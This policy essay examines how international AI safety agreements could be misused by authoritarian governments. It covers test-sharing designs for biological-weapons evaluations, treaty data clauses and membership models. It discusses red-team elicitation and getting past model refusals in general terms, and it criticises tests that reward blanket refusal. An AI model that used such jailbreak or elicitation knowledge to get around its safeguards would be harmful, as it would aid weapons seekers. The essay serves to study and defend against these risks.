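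It isn't clear how far China wants other countries to adopt its rules. Sheehan and Singer thought Framework 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese companies and ministries and didn't lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. Version 3.0 seems somewhat more outward-looking, since it calls for countries to align their AI rules and technical standards and names the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum. Officials are also developing the tests that such an alignment would need. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have started building a benchmark covering problems that worry regulators everywhere, such as data leaks and invented answers.

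A voluntary standard can also gain legal force through trade rules. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. They argue that this has given Chinese actors a pretext for making foreign companies in China follow telecommunications standards that favour those actors. They consider such misuse the exception and say the most influential standards bodies still work well.

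### How governments turned a rule on terrorist financing against charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. In October 2001, a few weeks after the 11 September attacks, it told countries to make sure that terrorists couldn't misuse non-profit organisations. The rule, now called Recommendation 8, described these organisations as "particularly vulnerable". Some charities did fund armed groups, but the wording also covered human-rights groups and village sports clubs.

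The FATF can't pass laws, but its members review one another's compliance, and countries with poor results can end up on its "grey list", which makes foreign banks wary of them. Governments therefore had a strong reason to regulate non-profits and little reason to avoid overregulating them. In a 2012 report for the civil-liberties group Statewatch, the researcher Ben Hayes found that reviewers had rated only five of 159 countries fully compliant with the rule. The five included Egypt and Tunisia, which were dictatorships when they were reviewed.

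In December 2020, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The government said it needed the law to fix weaknesses the FATF had found a year earlier. But the law also let the interior minister suspend the leaders of associations when prosecutors charged them with offences such as financing terrorism. Turkish prosecutors often bring terrorism charges against peaceful critics, so the minister could now suspend the head of a human-rights group before any trial. In October 2021, the FATF put Turkey on the grey list for other failings and urged it not to disrupt legitimate non-profits.

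Nicaragua's government went further, citing the FATF's standards while it closed thousands of organisations, including universities and Catholic charities. In 2022 the FATF expressed concern that Nicaragua was misapplying its standards to suppress non-profits, but took the country off the grey list that October because it had made the required reforms.

In 2016 the FATF dropped the rule's claim that all non-profits are particularly vulnerable. Its November 2023 revision requires countries to identify which organisations are at risk and then take "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures" without unduly disrupting legitimate work. Reviewers can now mark a country down for being too strict as well as too lax.

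The revision has helped campaigners more than it has helped the organisations that governments had already closed. A charity can now quote the FATF's own text against a minister who claims that the FATF requires a crackdown. But the revision didn't repeal any national law, and in August 2024 Nicaragua closed 1,500 organisations in a single day. Nicaragua would probably have closed them without Recommendation 8, so the rule mainly gave the government a respectable reason for doing it. The first reviews under the new wording are too recent to show whether governments will change their behaviour.

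An AI test can create the same incentive. If it counts only dangerous answers, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, and a censor can present each extra refusal as added safety. A possible remedy is to include questions that a model must answer, as the Chinese standard does, but to choose different ones. An international test for biological dangers could include ordinary questions about vaccines, past epidemics and laboratory accidents, and fail a model that refused too many of them.

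### Would it be enough to leave politics out?

Some proposals would prevent misuse by narrowly defining what an agreement covers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a Geneva security institute, argues that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and AI that escapes control. It cites the view of Sundeep Waslekar, lead author on a report about these risks, that international thresholds should serve only to prevent them. A treaty could also explicitly exclude political content, so that no foreign regulator would have to decide what a chatbot may tell people about Xinjiang.

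This approach works well for biological weapons, because a test can check whether a model helps someone grow a listed pathogen without anyone having to make a political judgment. It works less well for mass persuasion. An AI system that runs 10,000 fake accounts before an election is a plausible danger, but an exile newspaper that uses a chatbot to write a moving appeal is also trying to persuade many people. China's proposal to make AI-generated falsehoods a crime suggests how a government could use this category.

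A government can broaden even a narrow definition when applying it at home. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new virus. A government that treats such warnings as rumours could adopt the agreed test for biological weapons, add "rumours about outbreaks" to its domestic list of biological harms, and issue a single safety certificate covering both. The treaty would still exclude political content, but chatbots in that country would be unable to tell users about an epidemic.

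In Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, three analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, argue that China's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. They therefore want democracies to do more than leave politics out of shared evaluations. They call for global standards that ban undisclosed political censorship, and for government buyers to reject politically filtered models. China is unlikely to sign such a standard, so making it a condition of joint testing could also prevent cooperation on biological weapons risks.

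A disclosure requirement would be easier to negotiate than a ban. Each certificate could name the common tests that a model passed and list any domestic requirements separately, so that the European school would know what it was buying. Excluding political content would preserve the meaning of the international certificate, but a government could still censor the chatbots its citizens use. It could do that without a treaty, so the added harm comes mainly from the legitimacy that a shared certificate would give the censorship.

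### What a test can teach a rival

Bucknall and colleagues examined four ways cooperation on AI safety research could harm a participating country. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then considered how far four areas of research carry these risks.

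| Area | What makes cooperation easier | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about models or chips | It mostly confirms claims that the owner has already made | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols: written procedures and definitions | They record what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model | Governments may turn the process to their own political or commercial advantage |
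| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | High-level testing software reveals few secrets | Computing power has many uses, and a partner could tamper with the system |
| Evaluations: tests of ability and behaviour | Many subjects aren't sensitive, and tests don't directly improve a model | Tests can reveal techniques and secret knowledge, and joint testing may need privileged access to models |

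They think rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't conclude that rivals should avoid the last two.

Shared evaluations could be misused partly because they involve elicitation, which means finding the best way to get a model to perform a task. Testers need to do this because a weak attempt would make a dangerous model look safe, but the same method can make a rival's model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of how some models work. A test that scores a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress.

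Shared evaluations could also aid surveillance. Suppose a safety institute tests whether models can identify the author of an anonymous post from its style. The institute wants companies to reduce this privacy risk, but a security service could run the test on ten models and choose the one with the highest score. Language tests could be misused in a similar way. The Australian analysts report that the Chinese government funds Uyghur and Tibetan language models to monitor what people say online, in China and abroad. A shared set of Uyghur slang with expert explanations could improve those models, even if it was meant to help chatbots recognise threats of suicide.

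Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas of cooperation by the risks that rival states pose to each other, and a dissident would rank them differently. They consider protocols one of the easier areas because protocols reveal few secrets, but governments also use protocols to define "harmful content". As an example of a less sensitive evaluation, they suggest testing whether a model produces false or biased content. Such a test is safe for national security because it reveals little about weapons, but it may be one of the most dangerous for free speech because it asks governments to agree on what is false.

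### What scientists and safety institutes share now

Chinese and Western researchers already agree on much of what needs testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, a Chinese government research academy, and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. They took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers or governments.

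The consensus holds that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. Its priorities for biological and chemical security include thresholds for unacceptable risk and "uplift studies", which compare how far people get with and without a model's help. It also calls for filters that remove weapons-related material from training data and worldwide screening of commercial DNA orders. These priorities concern physical harm and leave little room for political content. But the document describes itself as a scientific consensus rather than a policy, and it doesn't specify which government would see the results of an uplift study.

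A smaller group of governments has gone further. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that emphasises measurement over broader questions of safety.

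The network's pilot exercise used testing software from Britain and Singapore to test a Meta model's academic knowledge, tendency to invent answers and performance in several languages. By its third exercise, in 2025, the network was testing whether AI agents leak sensitive data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The members began with subjects that reveal little and moved to more sensitive ones as they gained experience. Some of the most sensitive work involved only two countries, such as the American and British institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 before its release.

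A small membership reduces the danger that a hostile government will read the tests, but members may still disagree about what counts as harmful. Singapore's ministers, for instance, can order corrections to online statements they consider false, so a joint test for false information would need safeguards even within this network.

### Three ways to share a test for biological weapons

Suppose a government institute tests whether a new model, Larch 5, could help a novice make a biological weapon. It writes 200 questions about steps a novice would find difficult, and tries several ways around the model's refusals. Biologists grade the replies, and the model fails if it gives useful help with more than four questions. The institute could share this work with other governments in three ways.

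| What it shares | What recipients can do with it | What they could misuse | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | Build a comparable test | Advice on getting past refusals, and a way to measure a weapons project | Whether the institute's questions were hard enough |
| Pass or fail | Decide whether to allow the model | A list of models that give dangerous help | How close the model came to the limit |
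| Prompts and outputs | Repeat the test and regrade the replies | Working attacks on the model, and correct answers that experts have marked | Very little |

If the institute shared only its methods, it could explain how it chose the steps, how many attempts it made at each question and what its graders counted as useful help. Other governments would write their own questions. The institute could leave out its most effective ways of getting around refusals, but other governments' tests would then be weaker. This design is the easiest for a government to repurpose at home, because the government chooses the questions and could count a warning about an outbreak as biological harm.

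A pass-or-fail result reveals less than any other useful answer. But the recipient has to trust the institute, and a pass doesn't prove that the model is safe. Larch 5 might give no useful help with any of the 200 questions but still help with others. If it usefully answered 1.5% of such questions, it would have about a 5% chance of giving no useful help on 200 independent ones (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Someone who asked enough questions could find some that it would help with.

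A fail is more dangerous to share than a pass, because the recipient learns which model to use. The institute could tell the developer first, and other governments only after the problem was fixed. That won't work if the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, since anyone can keep the old version. Casper and Mindermann describe the spread of risks from such models as irreversible. Other governments would still need a warning so they could tighten controls on DNA orders, but they might not need to know which of the 200 questions the model had answered.

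Sharing prompts and outputs allows the best scientific check. Foreign biologists might notice that the graders had missed a dangerous reply or counted a harmless one as useful. But they would also receive questions about making a weapon, the tricks that got past the model's safeguards, and expert judgements on which replies were correct. The prompts could also leak to developers, who might train on them and get better scores without making their models safer. If the institute had copied prompts from real users' conversations, sharing them would carry the same privacy risks as sharing an incident report.

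A large state with its own weapons scientists, such as China or the United States, might learn little biology from this file, but a smaller state or a criminal who stole a copy could learn much more. The number of recipients and how well they protect it therefore matter at least as much as whether the recipients are rivals.

A sealed testing system could provide some of the benefits of sharing prompts without distributing them. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private. Several governments could each put 50 secret questions into such a system. It would run them on Larch 5 and release only a total score, so no government would see another's questions or the model's replies. Biologists would still have to grade difficult replies, perhaps inside a guarded building, and the governments would have to trust the hardware. The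 questions would need to stay fixed during each round, because a government that could keep changing them might use the scores to find where the model's safeguards fail.

The most practical starting point for an agreement that includes authoritarian governments is to share general methods and pass-or-fail results for a short list of named tests. Governments that already exchange weapons secrets could keep the prompts, outputs and best elicitation techniques among themselves. Other members would then be less able to challenge a result, so they should be able to submit their own questions through a sealed system. A member that disputed Larch 5's pass could test its suspicion without receiving instructions for a weapon.

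## Which treaty clauses keep information to its purpose?

The most dependable clauses limit what a government sends. If an AI agreement allows only a short list of technical facts and excludes personal data, a recipient trying to find a critic gets little it can use. Unlike this limit, rules about what the recipient does later, such as a ban on passing information on, depend on the recipient keeping its promise, which the sender can rarely check. These rules still help with governments that mostly obey their own laws, and they give other members grounds to stop sending information to those that don't.

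Drafters can borrow from a protocol to the Budapest Convention, from a US–UK agreement on electronic evidence, and from the rules that protect secrets during chemical-weapons inspections.

### Detailed data rules that nobody has tested

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol lets police ask a foreign company directly for a subscriber's name. Negotiators took four years and more than 90 meetings to agree on the protocol, according to Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

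Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Second Additional Protocol)* (2022) sets rules for handling personal data received from another country. The recipient may not use the data for an "incompatible purpose" or keep it longer than necessary, and must guard against discrimination when handling data about political opinions. It must be able to show who saw a person's data and what they did with it. The same rules apply to any other agency in the same country that receives the data. The recipient needs the original sender's permission to send the data to a third country.

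People can ask for a copy of the information about them and have mistakes corrected, although a member may restrict this right. Every member must have courts or other bodies that can provide redress, and an independent authority that can investigate complaints. A member may suspend transfers if it has substantial evidence of a serious or systematic breach. It normally gives notice and consults first, but it may suspend them immediately if the breach puts someone's life or safety at imminent risk.

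In return, members give up part of their right to refuse. They must accept that Article 14 satisfies their own data-protection laws on foreign transfers, and can then block a transfer on those grounds only through the suspension procedure. That is reasonable between countries with independent regulators, but if the recipient's regulator answers to its president, the sender has given up part of its right to refuse and received only a promise. Two governments can also agree to replace most of Article 14 with another arrangement, and the paragraph that allows this sets no minimum standard.

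The protocol is not in force, so nobody knows how well these rules work. It needs five ratifications to take effect. By November 2026, more than four years after it opened for signature, 52 states had signed it and four had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention on enhanced co-operation*.

### Who is off limits under the US–UK agreement

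The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows agreements that let a foreign government order data directly from American companies. The partner country must meet human-rights standards. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022, and as of March 2025 Australia was the only other partner.

The US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* restricts whom each side may target. Britain may not intentionally target US citizens or permanent residents, wherever they live, or anyone located in the United States. The United States may not target people located in Britain. An order must name a specific account, person or device, and concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Neither government may use an order to infringe free speech or to disadvantage people for their politics, religion or several other characteristics. Neither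 may issue an order on behalf of a third government.

An official must certify each order before it goes out. In the United States, a Justice Department team does this for federal, state and local authorities (Department of Justice, 2022). If the government on the receiving side decides that the agreement doesn't cover an order, the agreement no longer applies to that order. But orders go straight to the company, so that government may never learn of an improper one unless the company objects.

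A separate article covers requests for a subscriber's identity alone. It repeats the ban on infringing free speech but omits the three-year threshold and the certification. Identity is the most dangerous thing a company could disclose about a dissident who writes under a false name.

*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) is the best account of how the agreement has worked. In it, Salgado, who used to run Google's law-enforcement and information-security team, analyses a Justice Department report to Congress. By October 2024, Britain had sent 20,142 requests to American companies, nearly all under its surveillance law and mostly for wiretaps. The United States had sent 63 to British companies. Britain credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and identifying 41 threats to life in the first half of 2024.

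Those figures don't show how many requests produced anything useful, or how many Americans' messages British investigators collected while wiretapping someone else. Human Rights Watch (2019) and other groups had warned about this incidental collection, and objected that the agreement doesn't require anyone to notify the people wiretapped. The agreement requires Britain to seal, separate or delete irrelevant material, but British agencies do this internally.

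There is better evidence that the rule on onward transfer restrains a signatory. The United States needs British consent before it shares data from British companies with other countries. Salgado reports that a British data authority has been slow to approve these requests and disagrees with the Justice Department over how much the Americans must disclose about each one. The delay annoys investigators, but it suggests that the authority is reviewing requests rather than approving them automatically.

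The agreement was less effective against new surveillance powers. In November 2024 the Justice Department certified that British law gave privacy "robust" protection. By February 2025, news had emerged that Britain had ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of iPhone backups worldwide. Two members of Congress asked the attorney general to re-examine the certification, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Salgado adds that British secrecy rules limited what one company could tell the department about British practices, which undermines a system that relies on companies to object. After reports in August 2025 that Britain was dropping the demand, an American campaigner told Defense One (2025) that Congress should still amend the CLOUD Act to prevent similar orders.

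If two close allies with independent courts have these disputes, an AI agreement with authoritarian members can't rely on targeting promises alone.

### How chemical-weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter military sites and private chemical plants. The convention's members include Russia, China and Iran. The OPCW has to check for weapons without giving one country's industrial secrets to another.

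The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* keeps information to its purpose mostly by limiting what inspectors take away. They may ask only for the information they need, and may not record anything unrelated. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. The inspection report contains only facts relevant to compliance, and staff remove or simplify sensitive details if necessary before the report goes to other countries. Where possible, the organisation stores information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

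OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee can see confidential information about it. If a member alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate. Members must explain, if asked, how they handle the information they receive, but the annex gives nobody a right to inspect their files.

Confidentiality at the OPCW has failed or nearly failed in two well-known cases. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught near the organisation's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. As a member, Russia was already entitled to a good deal of information, but it apparently wanted more. In 2019 an internal document about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked. An investigation found that two former inspectors had breached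 confidentiality, but their supporters called them whistleblowers who had revealed suppressed doubts. An AI agreement with similar secrecy rules would therefore need a protected way for staff to report misconduct.

Neither case involved a government misusing inspection data it had properly received. The annex also protects states and companies rather than individuals, so a plant worker who appears in an inspector's photograph has no rights under it. It is useful for an AI agreement mainly because it keeps information at the site, where a rival has to break in to get it.

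### Eight clauses for an AI agreement

| Clause | Misuse it would prevent or expose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes and data types | Secondary use; citing the agreement to justify repressive laws | Design, if the reporting form rejects anything else |
| Ban on personal data | Abusive requests and secondary use | Design, if the sender removes the data first |
| Mandatory refusal of persecutory requests | Abusive requests | The judgement of the country asked for help |
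| No use in criminal or immigration cases | Secondary use by police and border officials | The recipient's promise |
| Limits on onward transfer | Secondary use by other agencies and countries | The recipient's promise |
| Notice and remedy | Mistakes and abuse that officials miss | Courts, preferably in the sending country |
| Access logs open to audit | Undetected secondary use | Design, if the recipient doesn't run the log |
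| Amendment by consent of every member | Expansion of scope | The voting rules, and members' attention |

A closed list could say:

> Members may use information received under this agreement only to detect, repair or warn of the faults listed in Annex A. Reports may contain only the fields listed in Annex B. Nothing in this agreement requires a member to restrict speech or identify users.

The last sentence would stop a minister from presenting a real-name law as a treaty obligation. The OPCW's rule that reports contain only facts relevant to compliance is a close precedent. Article 14 of the Budapest protocol is looser, because the recipient decides which purposes are incompatible. A closed list fails if it includes a category as vague as "harmful content", or if the form has a free-text box where a hurried engineer pastes a conversation.

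The ban on personal data could be just as short:

> Members may not send or request personal data under this agreement. A user's prompts count as personal data unless the sender has replaced them with an invented test.

The OPCW's practice of obscuring a plant's identity is a partial precedent for this clause, and a minimised incident report like the one described earlier would comply with it. The clause could still fail if a security service combined several harmless facts, such as a city, a date and an unusual task, to identify someone. In an emergency, police who need a name would have to use a separate channel.

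If the agreement allows any requests about people, it should require members to refuse persecution:

> A member shall refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish a person for political opinion, religion, ethnicity or a similar characteristic. A grant of asylum protecting the person from the requesting country is sufficient grounds.

The 1957 European Convention on Extradition already requires refusal in such cases, whereas the UN Cybercrime Convention only permits it. The asylum sentence helps officials who know nothing about the person, and several abusive INTERPOL alerts got through because officials lacked that information. The sentence doesn't help people who haven't applied for asylum, and a government friendly to the requesting state can always decide there is no persecution. A shared list of past refusals would help officials spot repeat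 requests, but it would also be a list of dissidents.

A bar on use in court has to cover clues as well as evidence:

> No authority may use information received under this agreement, or a lead derived from it, against a person in a criminal, deportation or asylum case.

The US–UK agreement contains narrower versions of this clause. Britain can stop American prosecutors from using British companies' data as evidence when they seek the death penalty, and the United States can object to British prosecutions that raise free-speech concerns. The clause is easy to evade because an officer who learns a name from an incident report can collect fresh evidence elsewhere and never mention the report. An intelligence service that follows someone may not open a case at all. The clause also leaves gaps if it names only criminal and immigration cases. Bloomberg Law noted that data from an American criminal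 investigation could conceivably reach a civil regulator examining the same conduct.

The onward-transfer clause should therefore apply inside a country as well as across borders:

> A recipient may share information with another country, an international body or an agency not listed in Annex C only if the sender consents in writing to that particular transfer.

The Budapest protocol and the US–UK agreement require consent for transfers abroad. This requirement fails when two security services share information privately without that consent. A sender could make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a report, such as one with the examples in another order. This would not stop a leak, and the sender could not tell which copy it came from if the recipient only described the report aloud.

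Notice is most useful before the information leaves:

> Before sending information that could identify a person, a member shall notify that person and allow 30 days for a challenge in its courts. A judge may postpone the notice, but not the court's review, to prevent serious harm.

Under Article 14, a member can meet its duty to give notice by publishing a general one, which the person affected may never see. The US–UK agreement creates no rights for private individuals, although it applies an earlier US–EU agreement on personal data that offers some redress. If a treaty requires remedies in the sending country, an exile does not have to sue the government she fled. Notice can also be dangerous if it goes to the wrong recipient. The US–UK agreement normally requires the investigating government to inform a third country when the target lives there, unless that would endanger human rights.

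Logs matter most when the recipient can't edit them:

> Members may read restricted files only on the secretariat's server, which records every access. The sender may inspect the record at any time.

Article 14 requires records of how an agency used a person's data, but the agency or another body in its country keeps those records. A log on a neutral server is harder to falsify, but it would show only that an official opened a file and for how long, so it would not reveal whether he photographed the screen.

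Finally, the members need a rule for changing the lists:

> Adding a purpose or a type of data requires the consent of every member. A two-thirds majority may remove either, or revise a technical threshold.

Thresholds need the looser amendment rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to revisit limits on training computation at least once a year, and cites researchers who suggest doing it every couple of months. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its list of chemicals through a simplified procedure, which they used in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, but they can't use that procedure to change the general rules in its confidentiality annex. Amendments to the Budapest protocol need every party's acceptance.

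If every member had a veto over new purposes, a government that wanted to add AI-generated falsehoods to the list of permitted purposes would have to persuade all the others, including any that worried the category would cover political satire. The veto wouldn't stop some members from signing a broader side agreement, or a committee from interpreting an existing category too broadly.

### When a cheat hides behind privacy

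The strongest objection to these clauses is that violators could use them to block inspections. A government secretly training a banned model could withhold data-centre records from inspectors on the grounds that they contain customers' names. Iraq used its complaints about spying to obstruct inspectors in the 1990s. Democracies also keep the option of refusing inspections. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president do so on national-security grounds, and other countries could cite it to justify their own refusals.

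Drafters can answer much of this objection by setting separate rules for verification data and personal data. A member would have to provide the verification data, which would include the number of chips at a site, their power use and the codes that record network traffic, but it could refuse to hand over names, prompts and customer files. The model is the OPCW annex, which lets a country protect secrets only if it still fulfils its duty to demonstrate compliance. A member that covered a machine to keep it secret would have to prove in some other way that the machine was permitted.

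Some records belong in both categories. A cloud company's customer list might show both that one developer rented chips under 30 names and that an exile newspaper rents a server. Inspectors could run an agreed program on the list inside the company's building and take away only the answer to one question, such as whether any group of linked customers exceeded the limit. If the member refused that too, the others could treat the refusal as a failure to show compliance.

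The program might still miss a well-disguised customer, and inspectors who suspected this would want the names. A small panel could examine the list on site, but its members would then know what is on it. Governments might accept that risk in a few serious cases if the treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Routine access to names would add little to a count of chips, so governments wouldn't need to accept it.

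### The second door

Even if all eight clauses work perfectly, the information could still be available through a different agreement. Suppose an AI company keeps a full log of an incident because the AI agreement requires it, and sends other countries a version without names. A hostile government can learn from the published case number that the log exists, then request the log under the UN Cybercrime Convention or a bilateral legal-assistance treaty.

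The US–UK agreement deliberately leaves in place other ways of getting information, namely legal-assistance requests, emergency disclosures and orders under either country's own law. Salgado found that Britain kept sending legal-assistance requests at the same rate as before. That isn't improper, but it illustrates that a new channel with careful limits doesn't necessarily replace an older one.

Storing the log in another country may not help either. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American technology companies wherever the companies store it. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend it* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, instructed diplomats in November 2026 to counter foreign concerns about the law. An international AI body that rented ordinary storage from an American company would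 have to consider whether that company could read its files.

Drafters have three ways to narrow the second door.

| Remedy | What it protects | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting the data | Everything that the agreement would otherwise have caused companies to record | Records that companies keep for their own business | Investigators can't go back for a missing detail |
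| Keeping it outside national custody | Files held only by an international body with legal immunity | The company's original copy, and anything that spies steal | Members must build and trust a secure archive |
| A clause on conflicting treaties | Files that companies and agencies keep because of the agreement | Requests from countries that haven't joined | Members' own police may lose access too |

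Not collecting data is the most reliable safeguard, because nobody can obtain data that doesn't exist, whether through hacking, a court order or a treaty. But incident investigators sometimes find months later that they need a detail nobody kept.

International custody suits data that inspectors will need again. The treaty could make the international body's archive immune from searches and court orders, as the UN's archives are. The body could also encrypt files so that no storage company could read them. Splitting the key between officials from several countries would make it harder for one government to gain access by pressuring a single employee. Immunity doesn't deter spies, as the Russian operation outside the OPCW showed, and custody achieves little if the inspected company keeps a duplicate.

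A conflict clause might read:

> Information that a person or company created or kept only because of this agreement is not available under any other agreement. Each member shall give effect to this rule in its own law.

The second sentence is necessary because the clause can't bind countries that haven't joined the agreement. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one country has joined both agreements and the other has joined only one, the agreement they share governs their relations. A member of the AI agreement could still owe legal assistance to a government that stayed out. But the UN Cybercrime Convention lets a state refuse assistance that its own law would forbid in a similar domestic case. To rely on this exception safely, the member would have to bar its own police from the protected files too, which many interior ministries would resist.

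An agreement could retain little information, put the most sensitive files in neutral custody and protect the rest by law. None of these measures covers records that a company would have kept anyway.

### One request for a satirist's name

Suppose someone publishes a satirical AI-generated video in which a president awards himself a medal for humility, and three million people watch it. The president's government reports the video under an AI safety agreement as "AI deception aimed at state institutions." It then asks another member, the country where the video company is based, for the account holder's name.

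The clauses above rule out the request without anyone having to judge the joke, because satire isn't on the closed list and members may not request personal data. An official can refuse with a form letter that doesn't accuse anyone of persecution. If the government tries to add political deception to the list, any other member can block it.

If the members had listed "mass persuasion" as a danger and allowed requests for names in serious cases, the outcome would depend on the official. He would probably recognise that a video about a medal was political, and the mandatory refusal clause would require him to refuse. He might hesitate if someone had edited the clip to look like real news and a crowd had attacked a ministry. In that case, the company could share technical details that help other platforms recognise and label copies, without naming anyone.

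If the official did send the name, the remaining clauses would offer much less protection. The government could promise not to prosecute and still send its security service to visit the satirist's parents. A log would show who had opened the file, and the other members could suspend cooperation. Notifying the satirist would help more, if the notice arrived in time to challenge the transfer in court.

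The government's prosecutors can still charge the unknown satirist with insulting the president, which carries five years in prison, and request the account record under the UN Cybercrime Convention. The host country can refuse because the video is legal there. It would lose that ground for refusal if both countries joined a protocol containing China's proposed offence of spreading AI-generated falsehoods, and if the host country's new law didn't exempt satire. The official would then again have to judge whether the request was persecution.

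A democracy might get the name more easily. British police investigating a similar video could ask an American company for the subscriber's identity alone, without the certification that other orders need. The US–UK agreement forbids using such a request to infringe free speech, but a company employee would have to notice the problem and object.

The AI agreement's conflict clause wouldn't protect the account record in any of these cases, because the company created the record to collect payment. The satirist would be safer if the company accepted prepaid cards and deleted old records. An AI agreement can leave companies free to do that, or take the choice away by requiring them to identify every user.

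## Who should be admitted, and what can be done about abuse?

An AI agreement can admit authoritarian governments without sending them everything its other members share. Every member could accept the same safety duties and receive the same urgent warnings, but only members with a record of protecting sensitive files would receive them. Losing access to those files would be the first penalty for repurposing the agreement. This penalty would take effect quickly and leave the offender's safety duties in place. However, a government that lost access might retaliate by no longer reporting its accidents.

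### Three membership designs

The narrowest design admits only states that respect rights. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and keep them from adversaries, with universal membership as a longer-term aim. In such a group, a person harmed by a leak could sue in an independent court, and newspapers could report it. Members could therefore exchange logs and test prompts that would be reckless to share more widely. A small group can also agree quickly, and some outsiders might improve their laws to join.

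In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues for universal membership instead. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances, and inspectors need to see the places where the danger is, including places they don't trust. Ryan also thinks governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He proposes a UN process on verification and a body with broad membership that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

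Universal membership on equal terms also means that nobody has to say which members are authoritarian, but a file must then go to every member or to none. Ryan's main precedent, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, doesn't really support equal terms, because the rivals that joined it accepted unequal roles. It has 191 parties, according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, but it recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states and forbids the others to acquire such weapons.

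A layered agreement would require all members to accept the safety duties but give sensitive data to only some of them. The argument for this is that governments don't always need to see the evidence behind a rule they must follow. For example, every country that uses a faulty model should know how to switch off the dangerous feature, but few need to see the conversation in which the model failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, expected AI governance to combine universal bodies with narrower groups of like-minded countries, so layers could also develop without anyone planning them.

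Reciprocity is the main difficulty, because China would be unlikely to report its laboratories' failures to a group that hid American ones. Sorting members by type of government would also cause disputes that equal terms avoid. The agreement could instead set conditions that any state might meet, such as an independent data-protection authority, courts open to foreigners and a clean record in audits. Some democracies would fail these conditions. Members would have to requalify every few years, since a country can become more repressive after it joins.

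| Function | Rights-respecting group | Universal, on equal terms | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | Detailed reports, but no duty on outsiders to warn anyone | Warnings reach everyone, but reports can contain only what the least trusted member may see | Everyone gets warnings and fixes; a few get logs and unpatched weaknesses |
| Compute monitoring | Members count their own chips while outsiders train what they like | Inspectors count chips everywhere, but every member sees where they are | Inspectors count chips everywhere; a neutral body keeps the locations and releases totals |
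| Evaluations | Members share prompts and the best ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Members share general methods and results, and argue about what counts as harmful | Everyone uses a few common tests; weapons prompts stay with governments that already share such secrets |

A limit on frontier AI would achieve little unless it bound both the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the world's most capable models. If it bound only one, the other could continue the dangerous work, and the first would probably abandon the limit when it fell behind. Democracies alone therefore can't enforce a worldwide limit on training, although they could still run good evaluations. In a layered agreement, the United States and China would have to receive the same verification data about each other, even if neither received the other's user logs.

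### Why authoritarian governments sign treaties

Membership rules are complicated by the fact that governments appear to sign some treaties they don't mean to keep. The UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, seems to be one example. It requires members to make torture a crime and to extradite or prosecute suspected torturers found on their territory.

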